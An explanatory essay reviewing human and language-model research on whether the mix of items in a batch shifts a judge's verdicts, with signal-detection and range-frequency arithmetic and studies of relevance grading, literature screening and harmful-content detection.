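# Do language-model judges change their verdicts with the mix of items in a batch?

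## How the mix of items shifts human raters, and how a model judge could be affected

A model judge is a language model used to grade, label or flag items, such as readers' comments, students' answers or the output of other language models. Researchers usually call the practice LLM-as-a-judge, which *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) defines as using a model to replace or supplement human judgement. Much of this work is done in bulk, and putting many items into one prompt is cheaper than sending them one at a time. Psychologists have found that when people rate a long series of items, their verdict on each one depends partly on the others. Anyone who has replaced human raters with a model therefore has reason to ask whether the other items shift the model's verdicts too, and in which direction.

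A moderator might have to decide whether a reader's comment under a news article, "People like you should not be allowed to vote," is abusive. The site's policy stays the same, but the 24 other comments in the queue could be nearly all friendly or nearly all slurs and threats. The moderator may flag the comment among friendly remarks, because it looks nasty by comparison, but approve it among threats. Friendly remarks may also have the opposite effect, because a moderator who has just approved twenty comments in a row may approve the next one too. Experiments with people have found both effects.

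### What people do when a category becomes rare

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports seven experiments with Harvard students. In the simplest, 21 students looked at 1,000 coloured dots, one at a time for half a second each, and pressed a key for "blue" or "not blue". The dots' shades ranged from very purple to very blue. For about half of the students, 50% of the dots came from the blue half of this range throughout. For the others, the share was 50% for the first 200 dots, then 40%, 28% and 16% over three blocks of 50, and 6% from dot 351 to the end. The proportion of items that truly belong to a category is called its prevalence.

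Students who saw blue become rare began to call purplish dots blue, while students with the constant mix judged each shade at the end as they had at the start. The change occurred in the middle of the scale, among borderline items, which are so close to a rater's dividing line that a small shift changes the verdict. Levari and colleagues call this tendency to widen a category when its members become rare "prevalence-induced concept change."

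Devine, Neumann and colleagues (2020) repeated the task with 60 younger and 60 older adults in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults*. Their percentages show the size of the effect more clearly than the earlier regression coefficients do. As blue dots became rare, the share of younger adults who called a dot a third of the way up the scale blue rose from 19% in the first 200 trials to 73% in the last 200. Among older adults, it rose from 30% to 58%.

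The Harvard students could not easily avoid the shift. In one experiment, Levari and colleagues told them that blue dots would become less common, but the shift still appeared. In another, the researchers asked some students to answer the same way whenever a shade came back, and offered some of these students a bonus of $10 for the five most consistent participants. The coefficient for the shift, relative to the group with the constant mix, was 22.0 with no instruction, 27.8 with the instruction alone and 15.3 with the instruction and the bonus. The instruction alone did not reduce the shift, and adding the bonus reduced it but did not eliminate it. A sudden drop in the share of blue dots from 50% to 6% had much the same effect as the gradual one. When the researchers instead raised the share from 6% to 50%, the category shrank, and students rejected shades that they had earlier called blue.

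Two of the experiments are closer to moderation than the ones with dots. In one, 48 students judged whether computer-generated faces were a threat. As threatening faces fell from 50% to 6% of the total, the students judged more of the faces in the middle of the range to be threats. In the other, 84 students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short proposals for experiments, which other people had already rated as ethical, ambiguous or unethical. One ambiguous proposal was to give participants a plant, tell them it was a natural remedy for itching when it actually caused itching, and record what happened. As the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, the students started rejecting ambiguous proposals of a kind they had earlier approved. Model judges are now given roughly the same job, which is to read a short text and answer yes or no by a fuzzy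 standard.

Some shifts of this sort are reasonable. Levari and colleagues give the example of a shopper who finds few yellow bananas and counts a speckled one as ripe. But a police officer should not start to treat jaywalking as assault because assaults have become rare. The standards in a content policy or marking scheme should likewise stay fixed when the mix of items changes.

It is unclear how general the effect is. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2025), cite later studies that found it in judgements of women's body size but not of men's. This difference is hard to explain with any theory that treats the effect as an automatic response to the mix. The leading theory of this kind is range-frequency theory, according to which people judge an item by where it falls among the others they have seen. In the ethics task, Devine and colleagues found a clear effect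 among younger adults but no significant effect among older adults.

Robert Wilson, a co-author of that study, had already offered a more mechanical explanation in a 2018 preprint, *Sequential choice effects predict prevalence-induced concept change*. He went through the data of Levari and colleagues trial by trial. In his model, as Devine and colleagues set it out, the probability of answering "blue" is 1 / (1 + e^−x), where

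x = b₀ + b₁ × (current item) + b₂ × (past items) + b₃ × (past answers)

Here b₀ is the person's general leaning towards one answer, and b₁ is the weight of the dot on the screen. The terms for past items and past answers are running sums in which each trial counts less as it gets older. Past items shift the verdict away from themselves, which psychologists call contrast. After a run of purple dots, for example, the next dot looks bluer. Past answers have the opposite effect, called assimilation, so a person who has repeatedly answered "not blue" is more likely to give that answer again.

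With an even mix, runs of purple and blue dots are both short, and their influences roughly cancel over a session. Once 94% of the dots come from the purple half, both sums stay near the purple end, so contrast pushes nearly every verdict towards "blue" while repetition pulls it towards "not blue". The "blue" category widens if contrast is stronger. Wilson found these influences even while the prevalence stayed fixed, and he could predict the size of people's concept change from their behaviour in that period.

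If Wilson is right, the shift depends on recent items and doesn't require a lasting change in anyone's idea of blue. A couple of dozen comments in one queue could be enough to produce it. His model does not explain all the results, though. In the dots task, the older adults relied more on their past answers, which fits their smaller shift, but in the ethics task the two age groups behaved differently without any notable difference in the fitted weights. Pace may also matter. Devine and colleagues report Wilson's observation that the original effect was smallest for the research proposals, which were about five seconds apart, compared with less than a second for the dots.

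### The opposite effect in search tasks

People who look for rare targets tend to err the other way, by missing them. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this low-prevalence effect in 2005 with a visual search task. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people in that study missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did. A moderator subject to this effect would let the borderline comment through among friendly comments and flag it among abusive ones.

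The low-prevalence effect also occurs outside the laboratory. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe tested mammogram specialists. The trade-press report *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* states that they missed 30% of a set of cancers in the clinic, where cancer is rare, and 12% of the same cancers in a test set where it was common. Airport screeners and drivers watching for hazards are also prone to the effect, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, and most attempts to reduce it have had little success.

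A change of standard explains only part of this. Someone who stops looking too soon misses a target without having changed their mind about what counts as one. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and they attribute most of the misses to wandering attention. But Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, lowered the prevalence of guns and knives in simulated baggage X-rays from 50% to 2%. Misses went up considerably, mainly because the searchers had become less willing to call an ambiguous shape a weapon. Of these causes, only that unwillingness has an obvious counterpart in a model judge.

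### Telling a changed judge from a changed mix

Both effects are easiest to describe as shifts in a decision threshold, which is how severe an item must seem before the judge puts it in the category. The hit rate (the share of true category members that the judge flags) and the false-alarm rate (the share of non-members that it flags) show where the threshold lies. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. When members are rare, the threshold falls in concept change and rises in the low-prevalence effect, to the extent that the latter involves a change in standards.

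A judge can also simply get worse at telling members from non-members, and then the hit rate falls while the false-alarm rate rises. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such decisions, keeps the two kinds of change apart:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance in standard deviations on the normal curve. A high d′ means the judge separates the two groups well, and a high c means it tends to say no. Levari and colleagues could not calculate either number, because there is no correct answer to whether a purplish dot is blue. Instead, they compared responses to the same shade early and late in the experiment.

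People who run model judges often look at a different number, precision, which is the share of flagged items that truly belong to the category. Precision is a poor guide here, because it moves with prevalence even when the judge does not. For a hit rate h, a false-alarm rate f and a prevalence p:

precision = h × p / (h × p + f × (1 − p))

Suppose a judge catches 90% of abusive comments and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. The first two rows below show its results on 2,000 comments at two levels of prevalence. The last two rows show what would happen if the rarity of one category also shifted the judge's threshold, while its ability to tell abusive comments from harmless ones stayed the same (d′ of about 2.9 in every row). The numbers are invented for illustration.

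| Judge | Prevalence | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 50% | 0.90 | 0.05 | 900 | 100 | 50 | 95% |
| Original threshold | 5% | 0.90 | 0.05 | 90 | 10 | 95 | 49% |
| Lower threshold | 5% | 0.95 | 0.10 | 95 | 5 | 190 | 33% |
| Higher threshold | 5% | 0.81 | 0.02 | 81 | 19 | 38 | 68% |

Precision falls from 95% to 49% between the first row and the second, even though the judge behaves the same way in both. It falls because the judge's 5% false-alarm rate applies to far more harmless comments in the second row. Someone who looked only at precision might conclude that the judge had become too quick to flag comments. At 5% prevalence, the judge with the best precision misses nearly twice as many abusive comments as it did before. A prevalence effect in the judge means a change in its hit rate and false-alarm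 rate.

Even those two rates can be misleading if the items themselves differ between mixes. A quiet week on a forum may bring fewer threats but more sarcasm, and the sarcasm will raise a judge's false-alarm rate even if its threshold has not moved. It is safer to compare verdicts on the same item in both mixes, as Levari and colleagues did with their dots.

### Why feedback matters

The first two rows of the table help explain how people can shift in opposite directions. When prevalence drops and the judge stays the same, its "yes" answers fall from 950 to 185, while false alarms rise from a third of its errors to nine tenths.

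A person in that position who isn't told whether her answers are right can notice only that she hardly ever says yes any more. She may suspect that she has become too strict and start saying yes more readily. If someone corrects her after every answer, she learns that nearly all her mistakes are false alarms, and she says yes less readily. Lyu and colleagues propose this explanation and tested it by switching the corrections on and off. Their attempt to reconcile the two literatures has some authority because Levari and Wolfe both co-wrote the paper.

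In the main experiment, 51 people online judged dots from the same purple-to-blue range. Each did 600 trials with feedback and 600 without. In both blocks, the prevalence of blue dropped from 50% to 10% without warning after the first 200 trials. Once blue was rare, people called fewer dots blue with feedback and more without it. The researchers defined right and wrong answers by splitting the colour scale at its midpoint, so they could calculate d′ and c, which Levari and colleagues could not. They found that d′ stayed largely the same, while c rose with feedback and fell without it.

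A second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes instead of colours, gave the same pattern with one exception. People who did the block with feedback first showed no concept change in the block without feedback. They seemed to carry over the strict standard they had just learned. Lyu and colleagues also mention a study by other researchers of fingerprint examiners, who showed the low-prevalence effect when they got feedback and neither effect when they did not.

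The human results make a shift in either direction plausible for a model judge, and no shift at all would not be very surprising. Nobody tells a model halfway through a batch whether its last verdict was right, so it might widen its category when members are rare, as people without feedback do. But developers train language models on enormous numbers of examples with known answers, so a model may be at least as similar to the exceptions, who were people fresh from a block of corrections and experienced fingerprint examiners.

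### How a model judge comes to see the other items

A model judge's threshold can shift when its instructions change. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compares 60 judge designs whose accuracy all fell between 92.7% and 98.3%. Their leniency differed much more. The leniency rate was 81.3% with a basic prompt and 52.4% with a long, detailed one. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), a more lenient rubric flipped between 32% and 70.5% of verdicts, depending on which of four models was the judge, and almost every flip went from unsafe to safe. Ambiguous items flipped more often than clear ones, by 3 to 20 percentage points, much as the middle of the colour scale moved more than its ends. Both studies changed the judge's instructions, whereas a batch of mostly friendly comments contains no instruction to be stricter or more lenient, so any effect it has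 on the threshold would be unintended.

Other items can affect a verdict only if they are in the text the model reads when it gives that verdict. Usually this happens because someone puts them in the same prompt, which Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, call in-context batching. The prompt holds the instructions once, followed by perhaps 25 items, and the model returns a verdict for each. This saves money because the instructions don't have to be sent again with every item. Xie and Alanwar cite a study of social-science labelling in which large batches cut token costs by more than 80%, and they note that at least one vendor recommends batching for moderation that doesn't have to happen in real time.

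A language model of the usual kind writes its output from left to right, and each new piece depends on everything before it. If x stands for the texts of all k items and y₁, y₂ and so on for the verdicts, the probability of a whole set of verdicts is

P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₖ | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁)

Every factor contains x, the whole batch. When the model writes the twelfth of 25 verdicts, its context already contains the other 24 items and its own first eleven verdicts. Xie and Alanwar describe a text channel and a verdict channel, which correspond fairly closely to the past items and past answers in Wilson's equation.

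A model judging a whole batch in one prompt differs from a student judging dots in two ways. The student has seen only the dots shown so far, but the model's prompt already includes the last item when it judges the first. The full text of the first comment is also still in the prompt when the model judges the twenty-fifth, whereas the student's memory of earlier dots fades.

Items can also share a context in one long conversation. The user sends comments one at a time, and the model gives a verdict on each with the earlier exchange still in view. This is closer to the students' situation, because the model can't see later items. *AMEL* (2026) studied this arrangement for yes-or-no judgements. It gave models a history of verdicts that were nearly all "yes", nearly all "no" or evenly divided, and measured how far the next verdict moved from a baseline.

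Batch evaluation here means judging several independent items in either one prompt or one conversation, so that the model can read other items when it judges each one. In single-item evaluation, each item gets a fresh prompt. People who treat batch results as if they came from single-item evaluation assume what Xie and Alanwar call separable verdicts, which depend only on the item itself and not on the other items or its position among them. The way the model generates its output does not guarantee that verdicts are separable.

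Separate calls, by contrast, share no context. Unlike a human moderator, a model that receives the borderline comment in a fresh prompt has no memory of the comments it judged earlier, so the share of abuse among them cannot affect its verdict unless the surrounding software carries something over. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* gives examples such as a revised text that arrives with its previous score attached, and a label that one stage of a pipeline passes to the next.

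Engineers also use the word "batch" for separate calls that a server processes together to use its chips efficiently. Those calls share hardware but no text, so this is not batch evaluation in the sense used here. It can still occasionally change a verdict, because the grouping of calls affects how the arithmetic rounds, and rounding can tip a near-tie between "abusive" and "acceptable" either way. Xie and Alanwar therefore compare the changes they find with baselines that capture this numerical noise, one of which runs the same prompts one at a time. Changes must exceed this noise to show an influence from the other items.

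## The view that judges shift their standard against the mix, as people do

On this view, model judges are harsher on a borderline comment when it appears among friendly comments than when it appears among abusive ones. This is the same kind of contrast that the students showed in the dots experiment. The case for this view rests on range-frequency theory and two experiments with language models, one on grading search results and one on screening research papers.

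### Place in the range and rank in the batch

In range-frequency theory, which the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed in 1965, an item's standing among the others has two parts: where it lies between the lowest and highest items the rater has met, and how many of those items lie below it:

judgement = w × (place in the range) + (1 − w) × (rank)

An item's place in the range is its distance from the mildest item, divided by the distance between the mildest and most severe items. Its rank is the share of items below it. Both run from 0 to 1, and w is the weight the rater gives to the range.

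Suppose a comment lies exactly halfway between the friendliest and the nastiest comment in its batch, and the judge weights the two parts equally (w = 0.5). In a mild batch, 80% of the comments are milder than this one, so the judgement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65. In a severe batch, only 20% are milder, so the judgement is 0.35. A judge that flags everything above 0.5 will flag the comment in the mild batch and approve it in the severe one, although the comment's text and the two extremes are the same in both. The difference shrinks as the judge relies more on the range. At w = 0.8 the judgements are 0.56 and 0.44, and at w = 1 they are equal.

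By the same arithmetic, if the comments are spread evenly within each half of the range, this judge flags everything above a severity of 0.38 in the mild batch and everything above 0.62 in the severe one. It therefore flags 38% of the mild batch and 62% of the severe batch, whereas a fixed threshold of 0.5 would flag 20% and 80%. A judge that goes partly by rank always moves the share of flagged items closer to 50%, which makes some of the evidence on language models hard to interpret.

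The theory also implies that a change in the range can cancel a change in the ranks. Suppose someone adds a bomb threat to the mild batch, and the threat lies two and a half times as far from the friendliest comment as the previous worst comment did. The borderline comment's rank hardly changes, but its place in the range drops from 0.5 to 0.2, which lowers its judgement from 0.65 to about 0.5. David Levari tested this idea on people in a 2022 paper, *Range-frequency effects can explain and eliminate prevalence-induced concept change*. According to Albrecht and Spektor, making a category rarer while also widening its range reduced or removed the effect. That is hard to explain if people respond only to how rare the category is.

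Range-frequency theory isn't the only possible explanation for the colour effect. In *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, Mühlbauer replicated the effect in two experiments and could predict its size and time course with the theory, but also with a rival model of how people set their decision criterion. She also found that a lopsided mix changed how similar people thought the colours were, even when they didn't have to name a category, so the mix may affect more than their choice of label.

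A language model need not rate items this way, but it can compare every item in a batch with all the others, and recent models seem to use such comparisons. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked models to rate how good or bad it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 to +50. Two models, GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5, rated the sums under three conditions: each sum in its own prompt, one sum after another with the model's earlier ratings visible, and all the sums in one prompt.

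The researchers fitted curves in which the strength of the rating grows as the amount raised to a power. With separate prompts, the power was between about 0.16 and 0.20, so a win ten times as large got a rating about 1.5 times as high. When the sums shared a prompt, the power was between 0.87 and 0.98, and a tenfold win got a rating seven to ten times as high. Ratings given in sequence fell in between. Range-frequency theory predicts roughly the shared-prompt result, because an item's place in the range rises linearly with the amount. The study shows that these models rate items relative to one another, but it doesn't show what a lopsided mix does, because it did not compare batches of mostly small sums with batches of mostly large ones.

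Albrecht and Spektor give a reason to doubt that models shift their standard as people do. They trained a neural network with a single hidden unit to sort numbers into two categories, using sequences in which one category became rare. On a lopsided test set, the network recognised all the members of the common category but only 61% of the rare one. People in the dots task made the opposite error. Albrecht and Spektor argue that models trained to minimise errors generally favour the majority category unless something corrects for it. A network this small, trained on labelled numbers, is a poor stand-in for a language model reading comments, but it shows that a system can be sensitive to recent items without shifting its standard against the mix.

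### Search results that look worse after good ones

The early evidence on language models comes from people who build search engines. They have begun to use model judges to rate how relevant each passage is to a query. An earlier study found that human assessors give later documents higher scores if the first ones they see are poor, an effect known as threshold priming. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same effect in four models.

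The researchers took ten queries from a public test collection in which every passage had an official grade from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a full answer). Each list began with four or eight passages that were either all grade 3 or all grade 0. Four or eight target passages followed, all grade 2 and the same in both versions of the list. The model scored the whole list in one prompt, and the researchers repeated this 20 times per query with new selections of passages.

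The table shows how much higher the targets scored after poor passages than after good ones, averaged over the ten queries. Positive numbers indicate contrast.

| Opening passages + targets | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | LLaMA2-13B | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 4 + 8 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| 8 + 8 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.13 | −0.05 |

On a scale with only four grades, half a grade is a large shift. For some queries, the gap exceeded a full grade. For a query about the flea's life cycle, GPT-3.5 gave the same kind of passage an average grade of 0.61 after eight good passages and 1.84 after eight irrelevant ones. GPT-4o, the strongest of the four models, showed the largest average effect at every list length, so these results don't suggest that better models are less prone to it.

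LLaMA2-70B is the exception. Its contrast was clear in the shortest lists and disappeared in the middle ones, and in the longest it scored the targets slightly higher after good passages. Chen and colleagues suggest that this may be anchoring, in which a high first score draws later scores up. The reversal averages only a twentieth of a grade and barely reaches statistical significance (p = 0.049). Among individual queries, five showed a significant reversal and two showed significant contrast, so the direction of the effect seems to depend on the query. GPT-4o also departed from its usual pattern on a query about how Medicare defines mechanical ventilation, scoring the targets lower after poor passages in the two shorter set-ups.

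Some contrast may be reasonable in judging relevance, because a passage that half answers a question is worth less to a searcher who has just read eight complete answers. The same reasoning doesn't apply to abuse, since a threat is no less abusive when it follows other threats. But the prompt defined each relevance grade by how well the passage itself answered the query, not by what it added to the others, so a model that followed those definitions would have given the passage the same score in both lists.

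The experiment also never had the model score each target alone, so it doesn't show which list distorted the scores, or whether both did. In the shortest lists, GPT-4o's average was closer to the official grade of 2 after poor passages (1.67) than after good ones (1.08). Because the targets always came last, the model had already written a run of high or low scores when it reached them. Such a run can pull the next verdict towards it, as the conversation histories did in *AMEL*. If that happened here, contrast with the passages must have outweighed it in most cases.

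These models are now old, and the follow-up does little to establish whether newer ones do the same. In *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) used a similar design on 49 queries with two Llama 3 models and GPT-3.5 to test whether telling a model to adopt a personality, such as a very agreeable one, would weaken the effect. They report how often each personality reduced the absolute gap between the two lists, but not the gap's size or direction. The published counts are therefore compatible with Llama 3 marking passages either down or up after good ones.

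Huang, Madala and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that the other passages matter in *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking*, but they don't report the direction of the effect either. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to pick out the relevant passages in a batch. For each query, they had the model judge one relevant passage 30 times in a batch of ten. When the batch was identical every time, the variance of the verdicts was 0.062, which reflects the randomness in how the model generates text. Shuffling the order raised the variance to 0.103, and also drawing new passages to fill the rest of the batch raised it to 0.113. By this rough estimate, the choice of other passages explains about 9% of the total variance. The share was similar in batches of two.

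Nine per cent is a small effect, but a different mix could have a larger one. Huang and colleagues drew the companions at random from the same 100 search results, so they never compared a batch of mostly good passages with one of mostly poor ones. They also describe a case in which a good companion should raise a passage's rating. A passage about sea urchins destroying kelp forests may seem irrelevant to a question about sea otters, until another passage explains that otters keep the urchins in check. When items inform one another like this, verdicts can justifiably shift in the opposite direction from contrast.

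### Screening research papers in batches of 20

Chen and colleagues built their lists to have extreme mixes. Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026), in *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, used natural mixes and compared batch evaluation with single-item evaluation. A systematic review aims to cover all the studies on a question, so reviewers first screen hundreds or thousands of titles and abstracts against a list of criteria to decide which to include. Most candidates usually fail, so one class dominates, as it does in moderation on a fairly civil forum.

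The researchers chose five software-engineering reviews with 6,642 candidate studies in total. The share of relevant candidates ranged from 2.9% to 53% across the reviews. Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-5-mini judged every candidate once in its own prompt and once in a random batch of 20. The table gives the net change, from single prompts to batches, in the share of a review's candidates that each model included, in percentage points. A positive number means that the model included more studies in batches.

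| Relevant studies | Candidates | Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9% | 1,812 | +7.8 | −0.7 |
| 3.5% | 2,048 | +4.3 | +0.6 |
| 10.5% | 1,527 | +3.5 | −0.3 |
| 17.4% | 955 | +10.5 | +6.0 |
| 53.0% | 300 | −25.3 | −11.0 |

Llama's verdicts shifted in the direction that contrast predicts. It became more inclusive in all four reviews where relevant studies were scarce and much stricter in the balanced review, where they were common. GPT-5-mini also became stricter in the balanced review, but it hardly changed in three of the others.

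The flip rate is the share of items whose yes-or-no decision differs between two conditions. It ranged from 5.6% to 26.7% for Llama and from 1.3% to 14.0% for GPT-5-mini. In the balanced review, Llama changed its decision on 80 of the 300 studies. Given the net change, 78 of these must have gone from "include" to "exclude" and two the other way. The changes would hardly be so one-sided if the effect only made verdicts more erratic.

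In the review where 3.5% of the candidate studies were relevant, batching moved 101 studies from "exclude" to "include". Only 29 of these were relevant, but that is about eight times the rate among all the candidates. Llama was mostly adding plausible studies, as one would expect if its threshold had dropped. Its F2 score, an accuracy measure that penalises missed studies more than false alarms, rose from 0.37 to 0.46, even though 85 individual verdicts got worse and only 29 got better. Someone who looked only at the score would therefore have missed the change in standard.

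Hida and colleagues also tested whether the models would adjust if told the true mix. They repeated both conditions with a sentence in the prompt that gave the share of relevant studies in the review. For single items, this changed between 0.9% and 2.3% of Llama's decisions and between 0.5% and 6.3% of GPT-5-mini's, with no consistent direction. In batches, it changed none of Llama's 6,642 decisions and between 0.9% and 9.3% of GPT-5-mini's, with little effect on GPT-5-mini's F2 scores.

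This result supports the contrast explanation. If a model used the mix to estimate how common relevant studies are, its verdicts should have changed when the prompt gave the exact figure. Llama's verdicts changed with the batch but not with the stated figure, much as the Harvard students kept widening what they called "blue" despite a warning. Stating the prevalence also did not correct either model's strictness in the balanced review.

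### Other explanations for the screening results

The main weakness of this evidence is that the mix never varied within a review. Reviews differ in topic and criteria as well as in their share of relevant studies. Perhaps the balanced review had vague criteria, and Llama applied them loosely when given one abstract and strictly when given 20. The reviews would then differ for reasons unrelated to prevalence. To rule this out, someone would have to put the same study into one batch with few relevant studies and another with many, as Chen and colleagues did with their target passages.

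Only one review was balanced, so the only evidence for the negative half of the pattern is 300 studies from a single source. Hida and colleagues acknowledge this and call it an observed pattern, not an established mechanism. Among the other four reviews, Llama's shift does not shrink steadily as relevant studies become more common, and the largest increase came in the review where 17.4% of studies were relevant.

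The size of the drop in the balanced review is also hard to explain with range-frequency theory. When 53% of a batch is relevant, about 47% of the studies rank below one on the borderline. If that study is also at mid-range, the formula gives it a judgement of 0.485 at w = 0.5, which is barely below the threshold. The theory therefore predicts almost no shift in this review, but both models shifted most there. The theory could still account for the drop if the models included too many studies when judging them one at a time, and many of those studies ranked low when judged alongside the others. That is plausible for Llama, which identified 92.5% of the relevant studies in another review when it judged them singly, but less plausible for GPT-5-mini, which identified only 36.9% in that same review.

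Each condition ran only once, with one division of the studies into batches. The single run is less of a problem for Llama, because its batch verdicts were identical with and without the sentence about prevalence, which suggests that they contain little random variation. A different division into batches could still have changed them. For GPT-5-mini, that sentence changed up to 9.3% of the batch verdicts in a review, so its three net changes of less than one point are weak evidence.

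Hida and colleagues suggest a different mechanism, in which a model given 20 studies together may drift towards including some middling proportion of them, regardless of content. At a prevalence of 2.9%, more than half of all random batches of 20 contain no relevant study. A model that tends to pick a few studies from any batch would therefore include some irrelevant ones. In the balanced review, where about 11 studies in a typical batch belong, the same tendency would make it leave out some relevant ones.

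The results cannot distinguish a quota from contrast, because the two explanations overlap. A judge who goes purely by rank (w = 0 in Parducci's formula) and includes everything above 0.5 will include the top half of every batch, which amounts to a quota. The explanations make different predictions only when the range changes and the ranks do not. If someone replaced the clearly relevant studies in a batch with even better matches for the criteria, a model with a quota would treat the borderline studies as before, while range-frequency theory predicts that the model would exclude more of them.

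## The view that judges move with the mix

The opposite view is that a model judge approves the same borderline comment among friendly comments and flags it among abusive ones. Its verdicts would shift towards the surrounding items, as people's do when they search for rare targets. The theoretical case is strong, because a system trained to predict does better if it learns which answer is common and favours it. The experimental case is weaker. It rests mainly on a study of harmful sentences in long prompts and a much larger study of conversation histories, and the larger study's published conclusion may have the direction of the effect backwards.

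### Why a predictor would favour the common answer

Suppose a judge cannot tell for certain whether a comment is abusive. Its best guess then depends both on the text and on how common abuse is:

odds of abuse = (how much more typical the text is of abusive comments than of harmless ones) × (abusive share ÷ harmless share)

Suppose a comment's wording is three times as common in abusive comments as in harmless ones. In a queue that is half abusive, the odds that the comment is abusive are 3 to 1, a 75% chance. In a queue that is 5% abusive, the odds are 3 × 5/95, or about 0.16 to 1, a 14% chance. A judge that flags any comment more likely than not to be abusive will flag this one in the first queue and approve it in the second. In both queues, it will flag a death threat whose wording is a thousand times as common in abusive comments as in harmless ones, so only verdicts on borderline items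 change.

This habit reduces mistakes. In the invented example of 2,000 comments, the judge with the original threshold made 105 mistakes at 5% prevalence, and the one with the higher threshold made 57. A system trained to minimize mistakes should therefore become stricter about what counts as abuse when it can tell that abuse is rare.

A language model could pick this up from its context. It is first trained to predict how a text continues, and after twenty verdicts of "acceptable" in a row, another "acceptable" is a good prediction. *AMEL* cites earlier research on few-shot prompting, in which the user shows a model some solved examples before asking a question. Models in those studies, including larger ones, favoured the most common label in the examples. In batch evaluation, a model's own earlier verdicts could have the same effect, even if it has no solved examples.

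Whether a judge should change its verdicts with the mix depends on the category. A radiologist can't see directly whether a shadow is a tumour, so the frequency of tumours is useful evidence. A moderator who only has to apply a written policy can read the whole comment and doesn't need to know how common violations are.

Many real comments fall in between. "People like you should not be allowed to vote" may be a joke between friends, and such jokes are more likely on a friendly forum. Even then, the relevant frequency is how often such jokes appear across the whole forum, and the 24 other comments in a prompt are a small sample of it. The sample is also misleading if someone sorted the comments by suspected severity before batching them.

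### What a very small network can show

The small network that Albrecht and Spektor trained, which favoured the majority category, seems to support this argument. It was of an older type that reads a sequence step by step and carries a small memory forward. It read five numbers between 0 and 1 and had to label the last one. The chance that a number x had label 1 rose steeply around the midpoint:

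P(label 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−20 × (x − 0.5)))

The training data imitated the dots experiment. The first 500 numbers were spread evenly over the range, but 90% of the next 500 came from the lower half, so label 1 became rare. The researchers then tested the network, without feedback, on 999 numbers, of which 161 had the rare label. Its hit rate for the rare label was 61%, so it missed about 63 of the 161, and it made roughly one false alarm. Larger networks and longer sequences gave similar results.

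The counts give a reason to doubt that this is a bias. Albrecht and Spektor describe the midpoint as the dividing line for the test, but that would put only about 100 of the 999 numbers in the rare category. If they instead drew each label at random with the probability in the formula, the expected count is about 155, close to the reported 161.

About 62 of those 155 would be numbers just below the midpoint that got the rare label by chance. A network that divided the scale exactly at the midpoint would miss all of them, so its hit rate would be about 60% even without any lean towards the majority. In an even mix, the same noise would affect both categories equally, and the network showed no bias there. The researchers also got similar results whichever mix they trained the network on, which label noise would explain more easily than a learned base rate.

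Even if the bias is real, it doesn't show which way a language model shifts. The network was trained only on labelled numbers, while a language model is trained on a great deal of text by people, who often judge things by comparison.

### Harmful sentences in long prompts

Better evidence comes from language models themselves. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, gave three small and now old models (Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) a numbered list of sentences and asked for the numbers of the harmful ones. The sentences came from three labelled collections of tweets and Wikipedia comments, covering hate speech, offensive language and toxic language.

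The main lists had 600 to 6,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads), or roughly 20 to 200 sentences. Harmful sentences made up 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% of a list, and each setting had 128 random lists. The researchers drew sentences from the same pools every time, so the harmful ones were, on average, equally hard to spot in every mix. The screening study by Hida and colleagues lacked this safeguard.

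All three models had higher hit rates and precision as the share of harmful sentences rose. The number of sentences they flagged stayed close to the number of harmful ones, but they often flagged the wrong sentences. When the same models judged one sentence at a time, they generally flagged too many. Llama flagged 76% of a hate-speech set in which half of the sentences were hateful. Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that a list helps a model estimate how many sentences are harmful, but not identify which ones.

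Part of the rise in precision comes simply from having more toxic comments in the mix, and the single-sentence results show how much. Llama's precision on toxic comments was 28% in the full collection, where 11% of the comments were toxic, and 76% in a sample where half were. Its hit rate was 98% in both, and it could not have reacted to the mix because it saw each comment alone. The table applies its hit rate (98%) and false-alarm rate (30%) from the balanced sample to the four mixes in the experiment.

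| Harmful share | Precision of an unchanging judge | Share flagged by an unchanging judge |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 34% |
| 10% | 26% | 37% |
| 25% | 52% | 47% |
| 50% | 76% | 64% |

An unchanging judge would also show a large rise in precision, so the rise that Ghorbanpour and Fraser found is not evidence of a shift. The share of flagged sentences is more informative. An unchanging judge with these rates would flag about a third of a list that was 5% harmful, but in the experiment the flagged share was much closer to the true share of harmful sentences.

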